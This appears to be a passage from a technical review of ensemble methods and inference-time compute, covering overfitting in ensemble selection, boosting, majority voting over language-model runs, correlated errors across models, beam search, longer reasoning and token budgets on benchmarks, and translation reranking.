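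This is overfitting in the strict sense. All of the selected ensembles lost more accuracy between validation and test than single networks did, and the amount of overfitting depended on the measure used for selection. Ensembles still had a benefit. Averaged over the tasks, one standard network reached 70.6% on the test images, while ensembles chosen from a varied pool of networks of the same size reached 76.8%.

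Mustafa and colleagues compared greedy selection from 976 trained networks with greedy selection from 60, and found that the larger pool gave no further benefit. The 60 came from the 15 starting networks that did best in a quick check on each task's images.

| Pool | All 19 tasks | Ordinary photographs | Specialised images | Scene structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 976 networks | 76.2% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 67.2% |
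| 60 networks | 76.4% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 66.8% |

The overall difference of 0.2 points is too small to show that the larger pool reduced accuracy. But training 16 times as many networks did not improve the overall result, and accuracy on ordinary photographs was a point lower.

Other precautions had mixed results. Caruana and colleagues had reported that letting the procedure pick the same model more than once reduced overfitting. The procedure can then give a good model extra weight when every new candidate would make the ensemble worse. Mustafa and colleagues saw no such benefit. Randomly resampling the validation images at each step helped slightly when they selected for accuracy but not when they selected for cross-entropy.

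### Learning weights for the members

Giving each member its own weight is more flexible than only choosing which members to include, so it overfits more easily. With 200 members and 200 numerical validation targets, a weighted sum with unrestricted weights can usually match every target exactly, even if the members' predictions are random.

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of using the weights from their genetic algorithm. On the classification tasks, keeping the best networks and giving them equal votes reduced the error to 0.71 times that of a single network, on average. Weighting the votes of all 20 networks gave the same figure. Using the weights both to choose the networks and to combine them gave 0.81. They blame overfitting for the higher error, and suggest that it didn't appear on the regression tasks because that data was mostly artificial and had less noise. The evidence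 for overfitting is indirect, since they don't compare the three versions' validation results with their test results.

Pineda Arango and colleagues tested a more flexible method on more than 240 data sets. A small neural network, trained on the validation data, takes the members' predictions and either weights them separately for each example or produces the final prediction itself. To limit overfitting, the method hides each member's predictions with 75% probability at every training step, so the network can't depend on the one member that happens to fit the validation data best. Results were generally worse with no hiding and with very high rates of it.

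The table shows classification error on test data, divided by the error of the single model that did best on the validation data. A value above 1 means the ensemble was worse than that model.

| Pool of models | Five best | Fifty best | Fifty at random | Greedy selection | Neural network combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Image networks, pool of 100 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
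| Image networks, pool of 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned image models, Micro | 0.68 | 1.07 | 6.68 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned image models, Mini | 0.80 | 1.07 | 4.73 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Models for tabular data | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Using the fifty best models instead of the five best lowered the average error in three rows and raised it in the other three, although results varied widely between data sets. The error probably rose because the extra models were worse, and the results for fifty random models show how poor some models in these pools were. As with the two unequal forecasts earlier, a weak member can make a plain average worse without any overfitting.

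The table shows the version of the combiner that produces the prediction itself. Its cross-entropy was lower than greedy selection's for the four image pools, but higher for the text classifiers and for both kinds of tabular task (classification and regression). On tabular classification, its cross-entropy was 1.33 times that of the single best model, compared with 0.97 times for greedy selection. Some other flexible combiners did very badly. LightGBM, a program for boosted decision trees, had a cross-entropy 3.6 times that of the single best model on the pool of 100 image networks and 5.4 times on the pool of 1,000.

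In a separate comparison of validation and test results, Pineda Arango and colleagues found signs of overfitting when they combined the members with gradient boosting or a random forest, and less overfitting when they used their own network. So a random forest can overfit a small validation set when it combines other models, even though adding trees doesn't make it overfit.

### Boosting

Boosting trains its members one after another. In AdaBoost, a widely used version, the procedure is:

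1. Give each of the $n$ training examples a weight of $1/n$.
2. Train a member on a sample drawn in proportion to the weights.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that this member gets wrong, and call the total $\varepsilon$.
4. Multiply the weight of each of those examples by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ensemble has the chosen number of members.
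6. Classify new examples by a vote in which each member has a weight of $\log\bigl((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\bigr)$, using its own $\varepsilon$.

Step 4 always gives the misclassified examples half of the total weight. Before rescaling, their weights add up to $\varepsilon \times (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon = 1-\varepsilon$, the same as the total for the correctly classified ones.

This makes boosting sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose one of eight training examples has the wrong label, and the first member classifies the other seven correctly. Then $\varepsilon$ is 1/8, and the mislabelled example's weight rises from 1/8 to 1/2. The next member trains on a sample of eight in which about four are copies of that example, so fitting the wrong label greatly reduces its training error.

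Arcing, a related method that Opitz and Maclin also tested, gives each example a weight proportional to $1 + m^4$, where $m$ is the number of earlier members that got it wrong. After three members, an example that all three got wrong is 82 times as likely to enter the next sample as one that all three got right.

In Opitz and Maclin's comparison, boosting reduced error far more than bagging on a few data sets, but on others it did worse than a single classifier, especially with neural networks. Further tests with noisy data supported the view that noise is partly responsible, and noise harmed bagging less. Zhou and colleagues found that, with 20 networks, bagging beat a single network on all ten regression tasks and all ten classification tasks. Boosting also beat a single network on all the regression tasks, but it did worse than one on three of the classification tasks.

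Comparing a boosted ensemble with a single network shows that boosting can reduce accuracy, but not how many members it takes to do so. When Opitz and Maclin boosted decision trees, they saw relatively large gains in accuracy up to about 25 members.

On many problems, boosting's error on test data doesn't rise even at much larger sizes, and it often keeps falling after the ensemble has classified every training example correctly. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) proposes an explanation based on the margin, which is the weighted share of votes for the right answer minus the largest share for any wrong one. An example with 60% of the votes for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one has a margin of 0.2. If adding members changes the split to 80% and 20%, the training error is still zero, but the margin is now 0.6 and the classification is less likely to change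 on a similar new example.

Larger margins don't guarantee better results, however. In *Boosting in the Limit*, Grove and Schuurmans (1998) built boosting methods that achieved a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost but did worse than it on new data more often than they did better. *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* describes an earlier experiment in which a method by the statistician Leo Breiman produced higher margins than AdaBoost throughout, yet performed worse on test data in almost every case. Grove and Schuurmans concluded that why boosting works so well was still mostly an open question.

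They also found that test error sometimes rises slightly after an extremely large number of rounds. Adding members can therefore be enough to make boosting overfit, but with clean labels the effect seems small and slow to appear. Wrong labels are the more serious risk, since boosting with only 20 members did worse than a single network on some tasks.

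## Experiments that vary the number of votes from language models

Repeated runs of one language model form an ensemble without any fitting, so adding votes can't cause overfitting the way boosting can. Adding votes can still lower accuracy if the model's most common answer is wrong on too many questions.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting over repeated runs, which they called self-consistency. They showed the model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, so that it also reasoned step by step before each answer. They expected correct solutions to agree more often than wrong ones. With 40 solutions per question, Google's PaLM model got 74.4% of a set of school mathematics problems right, compared with 56.5% for a single greedy answer. Accuracy rose with the number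 of solutions up to 40, the most they tried, but 5 or 10 gave most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its solution made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave its solutions similar probabilities.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Chen and colleagues tested much larger numbers of votes with GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice tasks: 151 school physics questions, 817 questions that test truthfulness, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 500 factual claims. They collected 400 answers to each question and simulated votes by drawing from these at random, with replacement.

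The experiments compared two systems, Vote and Filter-Vote. Vote returns the most common answer. Filter-Vote first asks the model to check each answer, then counts only the answers it judges correct. If the model rejects every answer, Filter-Vote counts them all. On the factual claims, the accuracy of both systems rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. On the physics questions, Vote's accuracy rose and then fell, while Filter-Vote's fell and then rose.

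The mix of easy and hard questions described earlier explains this, but a filter can change which questions are hard. Suppose the filter accepted 90% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones on the claim where 34% of runs gave the right verdict and 56% gave one particular wrong verdict. The right verdict would then lead by 30.6% to 22.4% of all runs, and more votes would help. A filter that accepted a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the right ones would increase the wrong verdict's lead.

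Chen and colleagues also derived the best number of votes for a simple test with two possible answers per question. A share $\alpha$ of the questions are easy, with a probability $p_1 > 1/2$ of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with a probability $p_2 < 1/2$. When accuracy rises and then falls, it peaks at about

$$K^* = \frac{2\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

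For the earlier test with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.45 in equal shares, this gives 5.9, and the best odd number of votes was 5. Accuracy rises and then falls with more votes if $p_1 + p_2 > 1$ and there are enough easy questions for the first extra votes to help. The published theorem reverses the condition on the share of easy questions, but the paper's simulations agree with the version given here.

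In 15 simulated mixtures, the predicted best number matched the observed one every time, and ranged from 1 to 30. The simulated questions met the formula's assumptions by design, so this is a weak test. For real questions, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to each question's accuracy. If a question is easy, the curve is

$$1 - e^{-c_1K - c_2\sqrt{K} + c_3}$$

where $K$ is the number of calls and the constants differ between questions. If it is hard, the curve is the exponential term alone. Curves fitted at six numbers of calls, from 2 to 100, closely predicted accuracy on the factual claims at other numbers. Fitting them requires the right answers, so a user has to assume that new questions will have a similar mix of difficulty.

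### Votes from newer models

Newer models often make few errors that a vote could correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 solutions per question. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the larger model improved from 98% with one solution to 99.6% with 15. The smaller model's accuracy peaked at about ten solutions and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo concludes that extra solutions can add noise, but the evidence is weak. The smaller model answered only 250 questions, so a single question changes its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Also, a second model chose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and its mistakes could explain the fall.

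How much a vote can correct also depends on how often wrong answers coincide. Let $p$ be the probability that one run is right and $c$ the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. With ties settled at random, going from one vote to three changes accuracy by

$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[\,p - c\,(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

On the factual claim, $p$ is 0.34 and $c$ is at least 0.72, so taking three votes lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points. If the wrong answers never coincided, three votes would raise accuracy by nearly 8 points.

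*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured $c$ for two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The network is the same in both modes, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 problems, drawn from five benchmarks, eight times in each mode. Reasoning raised $c$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH-500. The increase remained when the comparison included only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

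More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers produced about a quarter fewer errors than a single answer, with or without reasoning.

Agreement between runs doesn't reliably show when a vote is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 runs per question. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, when at least four-fifths of the runs agreed on an answer, it was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi notes that this figure is approximate because Ding's data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions. Althoubi also tried to improve voting by giving more weight to answers with signs of confidence, such as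 a high probability. Of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none beat plain voting after a correction for the number of tests.

### Where voting keeps improving or levels off

The best evidence for large votes comes from *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025). They generated at least 80 answers per question with 11 open models, using MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. From these answers they estimated the accuracy of a vote with unlimited runs, which was 0.3 to 23 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a single run in all 35 reported combinations of model and benchmark.

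The paper also plots accuracy at intermediate sizes for one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy rose between ten and 100 answers on all four benchmarks. For most of the other combinations, the paper reports only the two endpoints, so accuracy may have peaked between them.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some questions. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 64.2% with a single run to a limit of 72.2% with unlimited runs. At that limit, the vote was wrong on about 55 of the 198 questions, and a single run would sometimes have answered some of those correctly. The average rose because the vote gained more on the other questions than it lost on these.

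Komiyama and colleagues also reduced the computation needed by stopping as soon as one answer had a clear lead. On MATH-500, an average of three runs per question then matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten matched that of a fixed 100. Stopping early can't change which answer would eventually win.

### When different models make the same mistake

Using different models should help if their mistakes differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked whether they do, using existing answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

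Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the analysis accounted for company and design. This may be because the questions that strong models still miss have an especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase the number of shared errors, because strong models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

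*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even greater overlap on a test of legal knowledge. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The formula for three votes shows the effect such overlap can have. The table assumes three models that are each right with probability 0.4, independently of one another.

| How often two wrong answers coincide | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of three votes |
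|---|---|---|
| 33% (random choice among three wrong options) | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| 60% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| 87% | 40.0% | 37.1% |

In the legal test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the shortfall to shared errors. Weaker models in the group could also have caused it, and comparing the vote with the best model doesn't separate the two explanations.

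Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails at once, which sets a ceiling on the accuracy of any vote. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8%. For every question tested from multiple-choice GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right. When the models had to answer 79 of those questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on the same ten. With many models and four options, at least one will often pick the right letter by luck, so a high ceiling doesn't mean a vote can reach it.

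The correlation between pairs of models can't predict the result of a vote either. Suppose three models each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as if their errors were unrelated. Two very different patterns fit this description:

| Pattern of errors | All three wrong | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| All fail on a quarter of the questions; exactly one fails on each of the others | 25% | 75% |
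| None fails on a quarter of the questions; exactly two fail on each of the others | 0% | 25% |

The second pattern has the higher ceiling but much the worse vote.

### Adding weaker models to a mixture

Wang and colleagues had already found that mixing models could be worse than using the best one. PaLM alone scored 56.5% on the school mathematics problems, but a vote between PaLM and LaMDA, a weaker model that scored 17.1% alone, scored 36.9%. In a vote of two, neither model can outvote the other, so if ties are settled at random, the accuracy is the average of the two models' scores, here 36.8%. The three-model vote is more informative because two models can outvote the third. Adding GPT-3, which scored 14.6% alone, gave 33.3%. That is better than the three models' average of 29.4% but far worse than PaLM alone.

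The pattern persists with models from 2026. Josef Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a group's vote scored ten percentage points below its best member on a hard test and two points below on an easier one. To remove the effect of weak members, he then compared votes by three models of similar accuracy with votes by three runs of the single best model. The mixed vote scored 2.7 points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500 it scored 2.0 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

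In a mixture of agents, several models propose answers and another model, the aggregator, writes a final answer based on them instead of taking a vote. This allows the method to work on open-ended instructions. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared proposals from six different models with six proposals from the strongest of them, using the same aggregator. It scored each setup by the share of instructions on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the final answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

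| Source of the proposals | Score |
|---|---|
| Strongest model alone, without an aggregator | 53.1 |
| Six different models | 59.1 |
| Six answers from the strongest model | 65.7 |

The mixture scored higher than its strongest member, so the extra computation helped. It would have helped more without the weaker models, which scored as low as 25.4 on their own.

Li and colleagues also combined 30 answers from one model on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, then added a second model. An equally accurate second model raised accuracy by around 2%, while one that was 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%. On a combined test of knowledge, code and mathematics, where each model was best at one subject, the best mixture of models scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for repeated answers from the best all-round model. Choosing the best model for each subject gave 62.7%, but requires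 knowing the subject in advance.

A weaker model can improve an ensemble if its votes are weighted suitably. Komiyama and colleagues combined GPT-OSS-20B, whose limiting accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition was 90.0%, with a model whose limit was about 73%. The best weights reached 93.3%. That is one more correct answer out of 30, and they chose the weights using the same 30 problems. They also learned weights on the 2024 competition and tested them on the 2025 one. Across 165 groups of three models, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 and did worse in 59.

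### What a benchmark average can't show

Average accuracy doesn't show how many right answers a vote replaced with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies methods that change a majority answer, and counts corrections separately from new errors. The same counts are useful for evaluating voting itself. On 200 questions, a vote that corrects ten answers and introduces no errors raises accuracy by five percentage points. A vote that corrects 40 and introduces 30 errors has the same gain, but is much riskier for someone who was relying on the original answers.

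In Bahuguna's experiment with up to 64 votes, average accuracy rose slightly, but a small Qwen model lost accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. The largest loss was 47 percentage points, while a few questions gained as much as 66. The 56.6% includes even small falls, such as from a 2% chance of a right answer to zero.

Small differences between averages may also be due to chance. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) points out that a benchmark result depends on two limited samples, the questions and the model's answers to each question. More runs make the result for each question more precise, but 30 competition problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

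Even a precise average over a benchmark applies only to that benchmark's mix of questions. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the model was right 65% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones. The best number of votes was 1 when 40% of the questions were easy, 15 when half were, and 30 when 60% were.

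## Current models at different inference budgets: how often slower is better

A language model can take longer to answer because it searches a wider beam, collects more votes, writes more reasoning or has more parameters. These changes affect accuracy differently in recent models.

### Wider beams and more votes

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared beam search with voting on eight open models, generating more than thirty billion tokens. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a school mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999.

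No group of models gained from a wider beam. Accuracy fell sharply beyond a width of 2 for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. It fell more gently for two models without special training in reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy levelled off or fell.

Voting did better than beam search for about the same computation. QwQ-32B, for example, generated about 107,000 tokens per question with a beam width of 8 and 106,000 with a vote among eight runs. The table shows the average accuracy of the seven models that have results for both methods.

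| Test | Beam search, width 8 | Vote among 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 60.5% | 77.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.8% | 66.2% |

AIME 2025 consists of two papers of 15 problems each, so one problem changes a model's score on a paper by 6.7 percentage points. But voting scored higher in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and paper, and lower in only two.

It is less certain that beam search itself is at fault. Agarwal and colleagues ran the models through a commercial web interface and used only methods suited to one. Token-by-token beam search needs an interface that provides the probabilities of possible next tokens for every partial output and can continue each partial output the search keeps. They don't explain how they ran beam search this way, or whether they normalised scores for length. They also capped outputs at 5,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on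 the model, so some wrong answers may be unfinished. Without the scores the models gave their outputs, we can't tell whether pruning or the models' ranking caused the loss of accuracy. Still, the result fits Dalal and colleagues' experiment, in which wider beams brought no clear gain when the reasoning steps were ranked by probability.

Translation researchers now mostly avoid the most damaging beam widths. The recent experiments with language-model translators described earlier used beams of 5 or 7 at most, while the worst collapses occurred at widths in the hundreds. In translation, a narrow beam is often worth the extra computation, but little evidence supports widening the beam at all for long reasoning.

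More votes are a safer use of computation. With a large budget, the best method for every type of model was a vote among many runs, and Agarwal and colleagues report that the best achievable accuracy rose with the budget. Part of that rise is automatic, because someone with a larger budget can still use a method that needs less computation. The best result within a budget therefore can't fall as the budget grows, even if every individual method gets worse beyond some point. Chen and colleagues' falling curves for GPT-3.5 show that voting can become less accurate as votes are added.

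A vote also can't be taken until the slowest run finishes. For QwQ-32B, the longest of the eight runs averaged 18,300 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues tested a quicker method that starts eight runs and returns the answer of whichever finishes first, after 9,600 tokens on average. They count only 10,400 tokens in total for this method, which seems to leave out the seven abandoned runs. If all eight ran for 9,600 tokens, the total would be about 77,000.

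The accuracy of the quicker method, taking the first run to finish, depended heavily on the model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, R1 got 26 right with this method and 25 by voting. Qwen3-32B got only 12 right with the quicker method and 27 by voting.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their answers can become less accurate when they write more steps. Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), and they varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they used a token limit or a built-in setting to ask the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by the length of their reasoning.

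One task states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. With the longest reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were mathematical, and to about 80% when they were code. R1's accuracy with five mathematical distractions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning in the controlled version of the code task.

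The models' written reasoning suggests why they fail. They often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractions and tried to use every detail in the question. Some also recognised a famous puzzle in a trivial question and applied the puzzle's solution. When Gema and colleagues framed the counting questions as well-known paradoxes, more distractions tended to increase accuracy in the controlled version, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

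Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

The controlled version gives better evidence of cause because, in the natural version, a model may write a long answer because it has already gone wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, the three models that Gema and colleagues examined most closely all did worse when their natural answers were longer. But when asked for more reasoning on the same puzzles, Claude Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered.

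This failure can happen in a single run, without pruning or voting. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a long detour in its reasoning changes the probabilities of the possible final answers. Longer reasoning therefore changes each run's chance of being right, which adding votes does not do.

The two effects can also combine. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and longer reasoning lowers the chance of a right answer from 70% to 30%. With a majority vote among three independent runs, longer reasoning lowers that chance from 78% to 22%, so voting makes the loss larger.

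Gema and colleagues found no such fall in accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. Most of their tasks are artificial ones designed to isolate particular weaknesses, so the results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Agarwal and colleagues provide some evidence from less artificial questions. They compared each model's shorter and longer runs only on problems where the model had produced both.

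| Model | Easy problems, short runs | Easy problems, long runs | Hard problems, short runs | Hard problems, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

On easy problems, short runs were more accurate for all these models. On hard problems, long runs were much more accurate for Qwen3-32B and slightly more accurate for GPT-OSS-120B. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how developers trained them. As in Gema and colleagues' natural version, the models chose their own lengths, so the table doesn't show that cutting a long run short would have produced a correct answer.

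Longer reasoning therefore helps most on hard problems, with models that can use it. On easy questions, it may only add computation or cause new mistakes.

### Larger token budgets

Current models often work on a task over many steps, using tools and checking results as they go. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a larger budget helps with such work by giving six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI released the models between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers are at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

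The budget covered everything a model read and wrote in a run. When the text grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each submission was right. The gains in the table are averages over all the models and both kinds of run.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
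|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already high. TerminalBench's budget rose by only about a third, while the budget for Humanity's Last Exam became 78 times as large.

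Models also gained more on Humanity's Last Exam when they learned whether their submissions were right (15.5 points) than when they didn't (8.3 points). Few users can give a model such feedback on a difficult factual question, but it is more realistic in programming, where the model can run tests.

These results can't show harm from a larger budget, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful from its first correct submission onwards, even if the model later replaced that submission with a wrong one. The success rate can therefore only rise or stay level as the budget grows.

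A second analysis scored only the first or last submission from the runs without feedback. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because the models kept their correct answers.

A larger budget also doesn't guarantee more computation, since the model may not use it. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. This happened in every HealthBench run without feedback, and none of those runs used its full budget. The flat result on HealthBench is therefore weak evidence of what ten million tokens of further work would have done.

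AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds results from cybersecurity, where models can check whether an attack has worked. About 8% of the tasks in one set required at least ten million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. Models completed a simulated network attack, estimated to take an expert 20 hours, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens. A model with a small budget can run out of tokens before it finishes tasks like these. AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

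### One long run or several shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. On average, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

The benefit of using ten runs instead of one depended on how much work an attempt needed. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 per run. On FrontierMath, ten runs overtook one only at a total of nine to ten million tokens. With smaller totals, the individual runs were apparently too short to solve the harder problems.

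Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten shorter runs than with one long run, even at the full budget. Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse with shorter runs on TerminalBench. The FrontierMath comparison used only twelve problems, but splitting the budget tended to help newer models less on all five benchmarks.

The scoring favours the ten runs because it assumes someone can recognise a correct answer among them. A system that must choose an answer itself would usually do worse. Unlike dividing a fixed budget, adding votes increases total computation and leaves the length of each run unchanged.

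### Reranking translations

In translation, a common way to spend extra computation is to generate several versions and choose the one that an automatic metric scores highest. Because the metric is noisy, this tends to pick versions whose scores are too high by chance, as with best-of-N. Comparisons between inference budgets are even less reliable if a similar metric also judges the result.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual contest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that rerank their translations with a quality metric or minimum Bayes risk decoding. The final ranking relied on human judges instead.

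*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics for all but one language pair, but considerably lower with human judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT's results show that high metric scores can mislead, but not that reranking was the cause, because the systems differed in many other ways. For the 2026 contest, WMT planned to have people judge all the systems except obviously bad outliers, and to stop using automatic scores to drop weak ones.

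Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, measured how closely several scorers' rankings match human judgments. They took eight translations of each source text from the 2025 contest and ranked them with automatic metrics or with language models that compared two translations at a time. To reduce the effect of order, each language model compared every pair twice, once in each order.

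The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that a scorer ranks in the same order as people minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. Random ranking would average zero. The language models judged either directly or after some reasoning.

| Scorer | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Best automatic metric | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 16.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with reasoning | 12.4% | 19.8% |
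| GPT-5.4, direct | 20.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 22.6% | 29.7% |

The metrics were barely better than chance, so generating more translations for them to choose from would be a poor use of computation. The language models were much better, although GPT-5.4 picked the best Russian translation only 36% of the time when judging directly. Reasoning before judging made GPT-4o-mini worse and made little difference to GPT-5.4.

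Comparing pairs takes a lot of computation. Eight translations form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 judgements. Wu and colleagues' full system generates eight translations with each of two models, finds the winner of each group, and then compares only each group's winner with the other group's translations. This takes 142 judgements, rather than the 240 needed to compare all 16 translations with each other.

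They also asked a model to improve its own translation repeatedly, and used the metric COMET-Kiwi to choose among the versions. This scored higher than choosing among independent translations. But COMET, one of the two metrics they used for scoring, is from the same family as COMET-Kiwi, so the result may be subject to the bias that the WMT25 organisers warned about.

### Larger and newer models

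A larger model usually uses more computation per token, but it may use fewer tokens. Agarwal and colleagues tested R1 and R1-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek derived from R1. When a vote among eight runs decided each answer, R1 was more accurate on all four test papers, by between 3 and 27 percentage points. The longest of its eight runs averaged 14,600 tokens, compared with 17,900 for R1-32B.

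The effect of size is hard to isolate in other pairs of models. On AIME 2025, voting among runs scored 80.0% with Qwen3-32B and 46.7% with Qwen3-235B-Instruct. But the larger model had no special training in reasoning and could write at most 5,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the smaller one. It also uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so it isn't necessarily slower.

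McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally had higher success rates with large inference budgets, except on HealthBench. Newer models aren't necessarily larger, since developers also change the training. Averages can also hide losses on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

So a larger model is often a better use of computation than repeated runs of a weak one, but it isn't always needed. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which covers 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, reports that drawing on the whole pool could match the accuracy of each benchmark's best model at 85% lower cost. Users would still need a way to decide which model to run on which question.

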